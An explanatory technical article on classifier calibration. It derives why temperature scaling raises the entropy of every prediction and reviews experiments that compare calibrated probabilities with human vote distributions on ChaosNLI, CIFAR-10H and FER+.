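# Why temperature scaling can make a classifier look uncertain about items on which people agree

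## What do model confidence and human agreement each measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animals and vehicles or faces into emotions. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class along with the answer. People act on those probabilities. A hospital might let a program file the scans it labels with 99% probability and send the rest to a doctor. Engineers therefore check whether the probabilities match how often the classifier is right, and adjust them if they don't. This adjustment is called calibration. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one fitted number.

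Checking a classifier requires a correct answer for each input, which usually comes from human annotators. The annotators all choose the same class on some inputs and split on others. Their agreement and the classifier's confidence are different quantities, but it is easy to treat one as a substitute for the other because both take the form of a probability distribution over the same classes.

### From raw scores to confidence

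In natural language inference, a standard three-class language task, a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One example pair is "A man running a marathon talks to his friend" and "There is a man running."

The network first produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. Suppose the logits are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $K$ classes in all:

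$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order as their logits. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

The confidence of the prediction is its largest probability, 0.936. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

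$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. It is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum when the probabilities are equal. For three classes, that maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The marathon prediction has an entropy of 0.27 nats. Predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats. Some papers, including *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026), divide entropy by its maximum so that it always runs from 0 to 1.

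### Calibration is about groups of predictions

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the predictions it makes at 90% confidence, 90% are right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Nobody can check calibration directly on a finite dataset, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Researchers usually group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues plotted two networks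 this way on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older five-layer network stayed close to the diagonal. The modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, and $|B_m|$ predictions in bin $m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

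Suppose a classifier's 200 predictions are split into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above 0.5. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.45, and 22 of them (0.55) are right. The upper bin holds 160 with an average confidence of 0.90, and 136 of them (0.85) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. Errors within a bin can still cancel. If half the predictions in a bin are overconfident and the other half are underconfident by the same amount, the bin contributes zero.

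The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error. Pavlovic (2025) notes in *Understanding Model Calibration* that modern networks' predictions tend to fall in the top few confidence bins, which then carry nearly all the weight.

Pavlovic also gives an extreme example of what ECE can miss. Seven of ten pictures show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A classifier that ignores the pictures and always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, because it is right seven times in ten. The 0.7 matches the share of cats in the group but carries no information about any one picture. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so even a classifier that uses its inputs can have an ECE of zero without giving a sensible probability for a particular item.

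### What a majority vote discards

When many annotators label the same item, the shares who choose each class make up the item's human label distribution. The majority label is the class with the most votes, and researchers usually treat it as the single correct answer when they train a classifier and measure its accuracy and ECE.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per sentence pair. All 100 annotators chose entailment for a pair about a marathon. In another pair, the first sentence ends by saying it is "way past time to move it", and the second reads "It cannot be moved, now or ever." Here 34 annotators chose entailment, 32 neutral and 34 contradiction. The entropy of the votes is zero for the first pair and 1.098 nats for the second, almost exactly the maximum. A majority vote assigns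 each pair a single correct class with probability 1, after breaking a tie in the second case. The resulting labels give a calibration method no information about how much the annotators agreed.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that a good part of the disagreement among raters was reproducible, so it was not all carelessness that voting should remove. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale, and reasoned that noise around one true answer should produce a single peak. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single peak and one that could have several. For most pairs, the two curves predicted the held-out ratings equally well. Where they differed, the curve that could have several peaks usually did better.

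Annotators are sometimes careless. In ChaosNLI, the average annotator gave the expected answer on about 92% of the hidden check items, which the organisers had picked because nearly everyone agrees on them. A few dissenting votes out of 100 are therefore weak evidence that a second reading is defensible. So a clear item here means one on which all *or nearly all* annotators agree, and an ambiguous item means one on which they divide because more than one class is defensible.

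### Comparing the two distributions

With a model's distribution $p$ and a human distribution $h$ over the same classes, one can compare them item by item, with no bins. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD}(p, h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - h_k|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in a weather journal in 1950, squares the differences instead. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, and Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, both compute it against human votes, averaged over $n$ items:

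$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - h_{ik})^2$$

It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution.

Suppose the classifier outputs (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) for both of the ChaosNLI pairs above. On the marathon pair, the total variation distance is 0.064 and the Brier score is 0.0065. On the split pair, they are 0.60 and 0.53. The error on the split pair is therefore about nine times as large by total variation distance and about eighty times as large by Brier score. The Brier score squares errors, which makes small ones very small, so misplacing a little probability on each of many clear items barely changes the average Brier score.

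Comparing entropies is a looser test because it checks only how spread out the probabilities are, not which classes they fall on. A model that puts 0.9 on the wrong class can have the same entropy as one that puts 0.9 on the right class.

### Three datasets with many votes per item

Most datasets have one label per item, or a few that the organisers have already merged. Much of the evidence on calibration and human agreement comes from three exceptions.

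| Dataset | Items | Classes | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 (airplane, cat, dog, ship and so on) | 51 on average, from 47 to 63 |
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 sentence pairs, plus 1,532 short stories | 3 for the pairs, 2 for the stories | 100 |
| FER+ | about 35,700 grey-scale faces, of which 3,572 are for testing | 8 emotions | 3 to 10 |

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues built CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 human judgments on the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark. Each participant classified 200 images, with an obvious one every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who failed too many checks. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are tiny, and people make so few errors on high-resolution images that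 their votes would vary little. Most of the images are still easy. Singh and Pakrashi found that people agreed unanimously on 35.7% of them, but this understates the share of clear images because one stray click among about 51 judgments breaks unanimity.

ChaosNLI over-represents sentence pairs on which people disagree. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) deliberately chose 1,514 pairs from the SNLI dataset and 1,599 from MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. After 100 new votes per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. ChaosNLI also includes short stories, in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations for an outcome. These were not filtered this way, and their votes tend towards either near-agreement or an even split.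 Nie and colleagues expect that unfiltered sentence pairs would look similar.

In a pilot, Nie and colleagues also collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI pairs where all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, against 0.80 for the filtered SNLI pairs. They do not state the base of the logarithm, so the ratio is safer to use than the raw values. Five matching votes therefore do not guarantee that an item is clear, and results on ChaosNLI describe unusually contested sentence pairs.

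FER+ has the fewest votes per image. To create it, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, asked ten people to label each face in an older collection with one of eight emotions: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. They removed very rare labels as outliers. They also compared the majority label from smaller groups of annotators with the majority label from all ten. The two matched for only 46% of images with three annotators, about 67% with five, and more than 80% with seven.

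Singh and Pakrashi found that annotators were unanimous on 28.0% of the FER+ test faces, but this unanimity is weaker evidence of general agreement than in the other two datasets. If one person in ten would see a different emotion in a face, ten random annotators will still all agree about 35% of the time. With 51 annotators, the chance is below 1%.

### Calibrated on average, spread out where people agree

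Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence. Sixty are on clear items, and it gets all of them right. Forty are on ambiguous items, where annotators split roughly 55 to 45, and its answer matches the majority label on 30. It is right on 90 of the 100, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level and the bin adds nothing to its ECE.

The classifier's probabilities match the human votes poorly on both kinds of item. On each of the sixty clear items, it puts 10% of its probability on classes that no annotator chose. On the forty ambiguous items, its 90% confidence is far above the 55% of annotators who chose the most popular class. The extra spread on the clear items is called spurious uncertainty here, meaning spread in a model's probabilities without matching disagreement among people. The term describes only a mismatch with the votes, whether or not the classifier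 has made a mistake. A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still spread its probability across several classes on the items where people agree.

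## How does temperature scaling work, and why does it flatten predictions on clear items?

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling to correct overconfidence. They tested 19 combinations of a network and a dataset, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10% before adjustment, and the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%. Only two were below 1%, both on easy tasks where the network got fewer than 3% of items wrong.

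In further experiments, ECE grew when Guo and colleagues made a network deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers and speeds up training), or weakened weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They do not claim that these factors cause overconfidence, but they offer an explanation based on how networks learn. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one item is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly every training item correctly, it can still lower this loss by widening the gaps between its logits, which raises its confidence. The wider gaps carry over to new items, including those it gets wrong. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL rose, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

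If training has stretched all the logits by roughly the same factor, dividing them all by one number should undo most of the damage.

### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. A $T$ above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the distribution, and the probabilities approach equality as $T$ grows. A $T$ below 1 widens the gaps and sharpens the distribution, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero. In the marathon example, on which all the annotators agreed, $T = 2$ halves the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100, so the confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736.

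Temperature scaling can also be applied directly to the probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer as dividing the logits by $T$. At $T = 2$, this means taking the square root of each probability before rescaling.

The usual procedure for choosing $T$ has five steps:

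1. Train the network, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a calibration set, which consists of labelled items held out from training, and store the logits.
3. For a candidate $T$, divide the stored logits by $T$, apply the softmax and compute the average NLL against the labels.
4. Find the $T$ with the lowest average NLL.
5. Divide the logits of every future input by that $T$.

With $n$ calibration items, where item $i$ has the label $y_i$, the quantity in steps 3 and 4 is

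$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 0.02 when a prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, and 3.9, almost 200 times as much, when the probability is 0.02. The labels in $L(T)$ are normally majority labels.

The search in step 4 is easy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The minimum is unique as long as the network gets at least one calibration item wrong. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

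Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. The predicted class therefore never changes, and neither does the accuracy.

### Why one parameter became the default

Several related methods are more flexible than temperature scaling, and most of them also fit their parameters by minimising NLL on a calibration set. The oldest is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for two-class problems. It multiplies a single logit by one number and adds another. The table gives the calculation for each method and, where Guo and colleagues tested it, the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

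| Method | Calculation | Fitted numbers for $K$ classes | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | softmax of $z$ | 0 | 16.5% |
| Temperature scaling | softmax of $z/T$ | 1 | 1.3% |
| Platt scaling | two classes only: $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$ | 2 | – |
| Vector scaling | multiply each class's logit by its own factor and add its own offset, then softmax | $2K$ | 1.3% |
| Matrix scaling | replace each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus an offset, then softmax | $K^2 + K$ | 25.5% |
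| Dirichlet calibration | the same as matrix scaling, but starting from the logarithms of the probabilities | $K^2 + K$ | – |
| Isotonic regression | replace each probability with the value of a rising step function | depends on the data | 5.0% |

Isotonic regression fits the step function that best matches the labels. It assumes no formula and requires only that a higher input never gives a lower output. With more than two classes, the usual approach is to treat each class separately as a yes-or-no question and then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

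Matrix scaling made the CIFAR-100 network's calibration worse. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 numbers to fit, and the calibration set had only 5,000 images, so it overfitted. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, which made it almost identical to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration in these networks came from stretching every class's score by the same factor.

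They also wrote that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on image tasks, but in their results it had the lowest ECE of the six methods on 10 of the 15 image combinations. It had the lowest on none of the four text combinations. Overall, though, it was usually close to the best.

Temperature scaling had a clearer advantage in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer network misclassified 27.8% of the test images, and temperature scaling left that unchanged. Isotonic regression raised the error to 28.4% and matrix scaling raised it to 38.8%, because both can change which class ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro later proved that, among all methods that apply a linear formula to the logits or to the logarithms of the probabilities, only temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, preserves the top class for every possible input.

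Dogah calls temperature scaling the most widely deployed post-hoc calibration method for neural networks and attributes this to its simplicity, since it needs no retraining. Methods with more parameters have improved since 2017. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) penalize the extra parameters to control overfitting, and report substantial gains over the standard versions of temperature, vector and matrix scaling.

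### A higher temperature raises the entropy of every item

Temperature scaling flattens predictions on clear items partly because raising $T$ raises the entropy of every item's prediction.

The derivation is shorter with $\beta = 1/T$. Let $Z = \sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$ be the sum that the softmax divides by, so that $\ln p_k = \beta z_k - \ln Z$. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

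$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = \ln Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[z] = \sum_k p_k z_k$ is the average of the item's logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities. Differentiating $\ln Z$ with respect to $\beta$ gives $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and differentiating $\mathbb{E}[z]$ gives $\text{Var}(z)$, the variance of the logits under the same weights. So

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}[z] - \mathbb{E}[z] - \beta\,\text{Var}(z) = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$$

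Mattei and Loureiro give the result in this form. Since $d\beta/dT = -1/T^2$, in terms of the temperature it becomes

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the item's logits are equal, in which case the distribution is already flat. For every other item, raising $T$ raises the entropy. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) contains a separate proof of this. The formula depends only on the item's logits and $T$, and has no term for the label, whether the prediction is right, or how many people agree with it.

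An item with logits of 6, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.995 and an entropy of 0.035 nats at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ the logits are effectively 3, 0 and 0, so the confidence falls to 0.909 and the entropy rises to 0.37 nats, more than ten times its original value. If everyone agrees on this item, all of the added entropy is spurious uncertainty.

The rate of increase changes with $T$, and in this example it is 0.18 nats per unit of $T$ at $T = 1$ and 0.37 at $T = 2$. When nearly all the probability is on one class, the variance is small, so very confident predictions flatten slowly at first. How much they flatten depends on the size of the logit gap relative to $T$. With two classes and a gap of 20, the confidence at $T = 2$ is still 0.99995, so an item with a large enough gap loses almost no confidence.

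### Mistakes anywhere affect predictions everywhere

The other fact concerns how the fit arrives at $T$. At the minimum of the NLL, its derivative is zero. For one item, the loss is $\ln Z_i - \beta z_{i,y_i}$, and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_i[z] - z_{i,y_i}$. Averaging over the calibration set and setting the result to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik}$$

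The left side is the average logit of the labelled class, which doesn't depend on $T$. The right side is the average we would expect if the labels were drawn from the model's scaled probabilities. If the network is overconfident, the right side is larger than the left at $T = 1$, and the fit raises $T$ until the two sides match.

The condition has to hold only for the calibration set as a whole, so too much confidence on some items can offset too little on others. Guo and colleagues derived the same condition in a different way. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to the calibration items that satisfy this condition, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest total entropy.

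*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that fitting a temperature to one item at a time would give extreme values. When the prediction is right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and when it is wrong, the best $T$ is far above 1. A single $T$ fitted to all items is a compromise between these extremes.

Suppose a two-class problem has 80 clear items and 20 ambiguous ones. On clear items, the predicted class has a logit of 8 and the other class has 0, and every prediction matches the label. On ambiguous items, the logits are 4 and 0, and 12 of the 20 predictions match. If the two logits differ by $g$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$.

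The labelled class has a logit of 8 on 80 items, 4 on 12 items and 0 on 8 items, for an average of 6.88. At $T = 1$, the average expected under the model's probabilities is 7.18. The two averages match when $T$ is about 2.32.

| | 80 clear items | 20 ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that match the label | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Confidence at $T = 1$ | 0.9997 | 0.982 |
| Confidence at $T = 2.32$ | 0.969 | 0.848 |
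| Average NLL at $T = 1$ | 0.0003 | 1.62 |
| Average NLL at $T = 2.32$ | 0.032 | 0.85 |
| Entropy at $T = 1$ (nats) | 0.003 | 0.090 |
| Entropy at $T = 2.32$ (nats) | 0.138 | 0.426 |

Before temperature scaling, the model was almost perfectly calibrated on the clear items. Afterwards, it is underconfident on them by three percentage points and still overconfident on the ambiguous items by 25 points. The shared temperature suits neither group. Fitting $T$ to the clear items alone would push it towards zero, while the ambiguous items would need a $T$ of about 9.9 to bring their confidence down to 0.60.

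Temperature scaling produces this outcome because it lowers the total loss. The loss on the clear items rises about a hundredfold, but it starts so low that the increase is very small compared with the reduction on the eight confident mistakes. The average NLL falls from 0.324 to 0.196.

At the fitted $T$, the average entropy of the predictions is also 0.196. An item's loss is $\ln Z - \beta z_y$ and its entropy is $\ln Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$, so the two averages are equal whenever the pooled balance holds. The loss on the labels therefore fixes the total entropy of the predictions, but not how it is divided among the items. In this example, the predictions have 19.6 nats of entropy in total, and 11.1 of them are on the 80 clear items, where the model made no mistakes.

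The amount of flattening depends on how much the two groups' logits differed before scaling. The next table compares three cases that differ only in the size of the gaps. ECE is about 0.08 in all three before scaling, and the last column gives ECE after scaling, using 15 equal-width bins.

| Gap on clear items | Gap on ambiguous items | Fitted $T$ | Confidence on clear items | Confidence on ambiguous items | ECE |
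|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3.99 | 0.993 | 0.732 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.32 | 0.969 | 0.848 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.28 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.00 |

If the network already gives clear items much larger gaps than ambiguous ones, as in the top row, a single temperature can lower confidence on the ambiguous items while barely changing it on the clear ones. The top row has the highest $T$ but the least flattening on clear items, so a high fitted temperature alone doesn't show that predictions on clear items have become too flat.

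If the gaps are the same, every item gets a confidence of 0.92, which is the overall accuracy. This is the worst result for the clear items, but it is the only one with an ECE of zero.

Confident mistakes can also come from ordinary network errors or wrong labels, which have the same effect as ambiguity. Suppose the network correctly classifies 100 clear items, each with a gap of 8, but one of them has the wrong label. The fitted $T$ is then 1.74, and the confidence on each of the 100 items drops from 0.9997 to 0.99.

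Large temperatures still occur in current systems. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators, and the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. The fitted temperatures cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At $T = 9$, a two-class prediction with a logit gap of 8 falls from a confidence of 0.9997 to 0.71. The effect on clear items depends on the logit gaps those models produce, as in the table above.

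### When the effect is absent or reversed

Not every network is overconfident. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes that the 2017 work found modern networks poorly calibrated, while a 2021 study argued that the networks of that year were calibrated. If the pooled balance already holds at $T = 1$, temperature scaling changes nothing. If a network is underconfident, the fitted $T$ is below 1, which lowers the entropy of every prediction and makes it sharper.

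Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two networks to sort brain scans into three types of tumour and a no-tumour class. Both were about 96% accurate but less confident than that, and the fitted temperature averaged 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.066 to 0.020 for one network and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other. Sharma had trained both with label smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the correct class in each training label and spreads it over all the classes. With Sharma's setting and four classes, the usual formula gives the correct class a target of 0.925 instead of 1. This probably explains the underconfidence, because a network that reproduced those targets exactly would be less confident than it is accurate.

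A very large correction can also sharpen predictions. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for a leading image classifier on half of the ImageNet validation set, and ECE on the other half dropped from 0.262 to 0.030. They don't report the temperature, but the best ImageNet classifiers are wrong on only about a tenth of the images. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. Most of the 0.262 must therefore have been underconfidence, so the fitted $T$ was almost certainly below 1.

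Sharpening removes spread from predictions on clear items, but it also raises the confidence of wrong predictions. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect two lung conditions in X-rays from one collection, and fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 on 202 images from the same collection. They then applied these temperatures to X-rays from another hospital system. ECE barely changed, but the average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. Part of the problem is the move to a new hospital, because a temperature fitted on one set of images may not suit another.

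If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so there is no best value, and an unrestricted fit would push every confidence towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a perfect score is more likely to mean that the calibration set is too small than that the network is perfect. One of their suggested fixes is to forbid values of $T$ below 1.

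Ambiguous items don't always push $T$ up. They did in the two-group example because 40% of the predictions on them didn't match the label. If the network predicts the majority label on every ambiguous item, and that is the label used for fitting, those items affect the NLL in the same way as clear ones and pull $T$ down. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three clusters, but the majority label within that cluster was always the same. The fitted $T$ was 0.62, which sharpened the predictions on all three clusters, including the ambiguous one. So whether clear items gain or lose confidence depends on how often the network disagrees with the labels and how confident it is when it does. Disagreement among people affects $T$ only through its effect on those mistakes.

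### Why more flexible methods share a limit

Some of the flattening in the two-group example occurs because temperature scaling has only one parameter. Isotonic regression would remove the flattening completely. The clear and ambiguous items have different confidences before calibration, 0.9997 and 0.982, so the step function it fits can map the clear items to 1.00 and the ambiguous ones to 0.60, which are their rates of agreement with the labels. Platt scaling adds an offset, but this helps only if the network leans too far towards one class. If the example is symmetric between the two classes, the best offset is zero and Platt scaling gives the same result as temperature scaling.

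Vector scaling can treat classes differently, which *probly* (2026) describes as its advantage over temperature scaling, since a network may be overconfident about some classes and not others. If most of the ambiguous photographs in a collection show cats or dogs, vector scaling could lower the confidence of cat and dog predictions and leave ships and lorries alone. However, it would still lower confidence on clear photographs of cats. Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration can also adjust the logit for "cat" according to the logits of all the other classes.

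Each of these methods uses a fixed function to convert the network's scores for an item into probabilities. None of them uses the photograph or sentence itself, or the annotators' votes after fitting, so a clear item and an ambiguous item with the same scores get the same probabilities. This also holds for Dirichlet calibration and isotonic regression, which start from probabilities instead of logits, because items with the same logits have the same probabilities. Isotonic regression can even remove differences between items, because it gives all inputs on the same step the same output.

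For a group of items with identical scores, the output that minimises NLL is the share of each label in the group. If 80 items are clear and 20 are ambiguous, and the network's answer matches the label on 92 of the 100, the best possible confidence is 0.92 for all of them. This case is the bottom row of the table of gaps, and a more flexible function of the scores can't improve on it. Separating the clear items from the ambiguous ones requires information that the scores don't contain, which a method could use by computing the temperature from the input itself.

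## What have experiments found when calibrated predictions are compared with human votes?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference* that a calibrated network's probabilities match the shares of human votes. If so, nobody would need to collect many labels per item. In their view, a network learns the ambiguity of language even from majority labels, but overconfidence hides it, and any standard calibration method should reveal it. If a network is right on 70% of the pairs it labels with 70% confidence, they read the 70% as the share of people who would choose that answer for each pair. Calibration is defined over groups of items and doesn't guarantee this for single ones, so the claim has to be tested against votes.

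They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on about 943,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI with one label each. They then calibrated it either with temperature scaling or by further training with label smoothing, which gave the majority class a target of 0.8 for SNLI or 0.6 for MNLI and split the rest between the other two classes. For comparison, they also continued training on the vote shares of pairs with five votes each. They tested every version on ChaosNLI.

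Their measure of fit builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the votes $h$ to the prediction $p$:

$$\text{KL}(h\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the prediction for a class that people choose approaches zero. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint $m = (p+h)/2$:

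$$\text{JS}(p,h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(h\,\|\,m)}$$

| Version of the network | ECE, SNLI pairs | JS distance, SNLI pairs | ECE, MNLI pairs | JS distance, MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.134 | 0.244 | 0.297 | 0.343 |
| Label smoothing | 0.029 | 0.233 | 0.018 | 0.255 |
| Temperature scaling ($T$ = 2.0 and 4.0) | 0.024 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.233 |
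| Further training on vote shares | 0.051 | 0.192 | 0.204 | 0.276 |

Both calibration methods brought the predictions closer to the votes, and on the MNLI pairs both did better than training on vote shares. On the SNLI pairs, however, label smoothing gave predictions further from the votes than training on votes did, despite a lower ECE, so a low ECE doesn't ensure a good match. Wang and colleagues used the test pairs to choose the temperatures of 2.0 and 4.0, which they acknowledge is acceptable only as a case study.

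### The same temperature on contested and ordinary pairs

Wang and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the other SNLI and MNLI pairs with five votes each. This five-vote collection excludes the ChaosNLI pairs, and so many of the contested ones. The network matched the majority label on 93% of the remaining SNLI pairs and 87% of the remaining MNLI pairs. The results allow a comparison at the same temperature.

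| Pairs | $T$ | ECE before and after | JS distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary | 1.2 | 0.019 → 0.004 | 0.165 → 0.174 |
| SNLI, in ChaosNLI | 1.2 | 0.134 → 0.109 | 0.244 → 0.227 |
| MNLI, ordinary | 1.5 | 0.055 → 0.014 | 0.190 → 0.220 |
| MNLI, in ChaosNLI | 1.5 | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.343 → 0.290 |

ECE fell in all four rows. The distance from the votes fell on the contested pairs and rose on the ordinary ones, although both groups used the same network and temperature. The ordinary SNLI pairs outnumber the contested ones twelve to one, so the average distance over both groups rose from 0.171 to 0.178.

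Wang and colleagues suspected that five votes are too few to show how people divide, which could explain part of the rise. Suppose there are two classes and, on every pair, one person in ten would choose the less popular class. Five random annotators will all agree 59% of the time, so the recorded votes often look more unanimous than the population is. Averaged over the possible sets of five votes, a prediction of 0.95 for the majority class has a JS distance of 0.159 from the recorded votes, while the true value of 0.90 has a distance of 0.166. A network could therefore move closer to the true split and still score worse. But if everyone does agree on a pair, five votes record that correctly, and flattening a correct prediction moves it further from the truth.

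Another of their experiments suggests that the confident predictions needed no flattening. They grouped the ordinary SNLI pairs by the network's confidence and looked for the best amount of label smoothing in each group. The network's confidence was above 0.9 on 15,371 of the 18,152 pairs. It was right on 97% of these, and no smoothing worked best. Further training on vote shares made the network underconfident on this group and moved its predictions further from the votes.

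### Matching the average entropy

*Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) had earlier adjusted predictions without using accuracy. The researchers tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 500 ChaosNLI pairs from SNLI and 500 from MNLI. On the SNLI pairs, average entropy was 0.345 for the model's predictions and 0.563 for the human votes. The researchers raised the temperature until the two averages roughly matched, which took a $T$ of 1.75 for SNLI and 2 for MNLI. KL divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.281 on the SNLI pairs and from 0.799 to 0.324 on the MNLI pairs.

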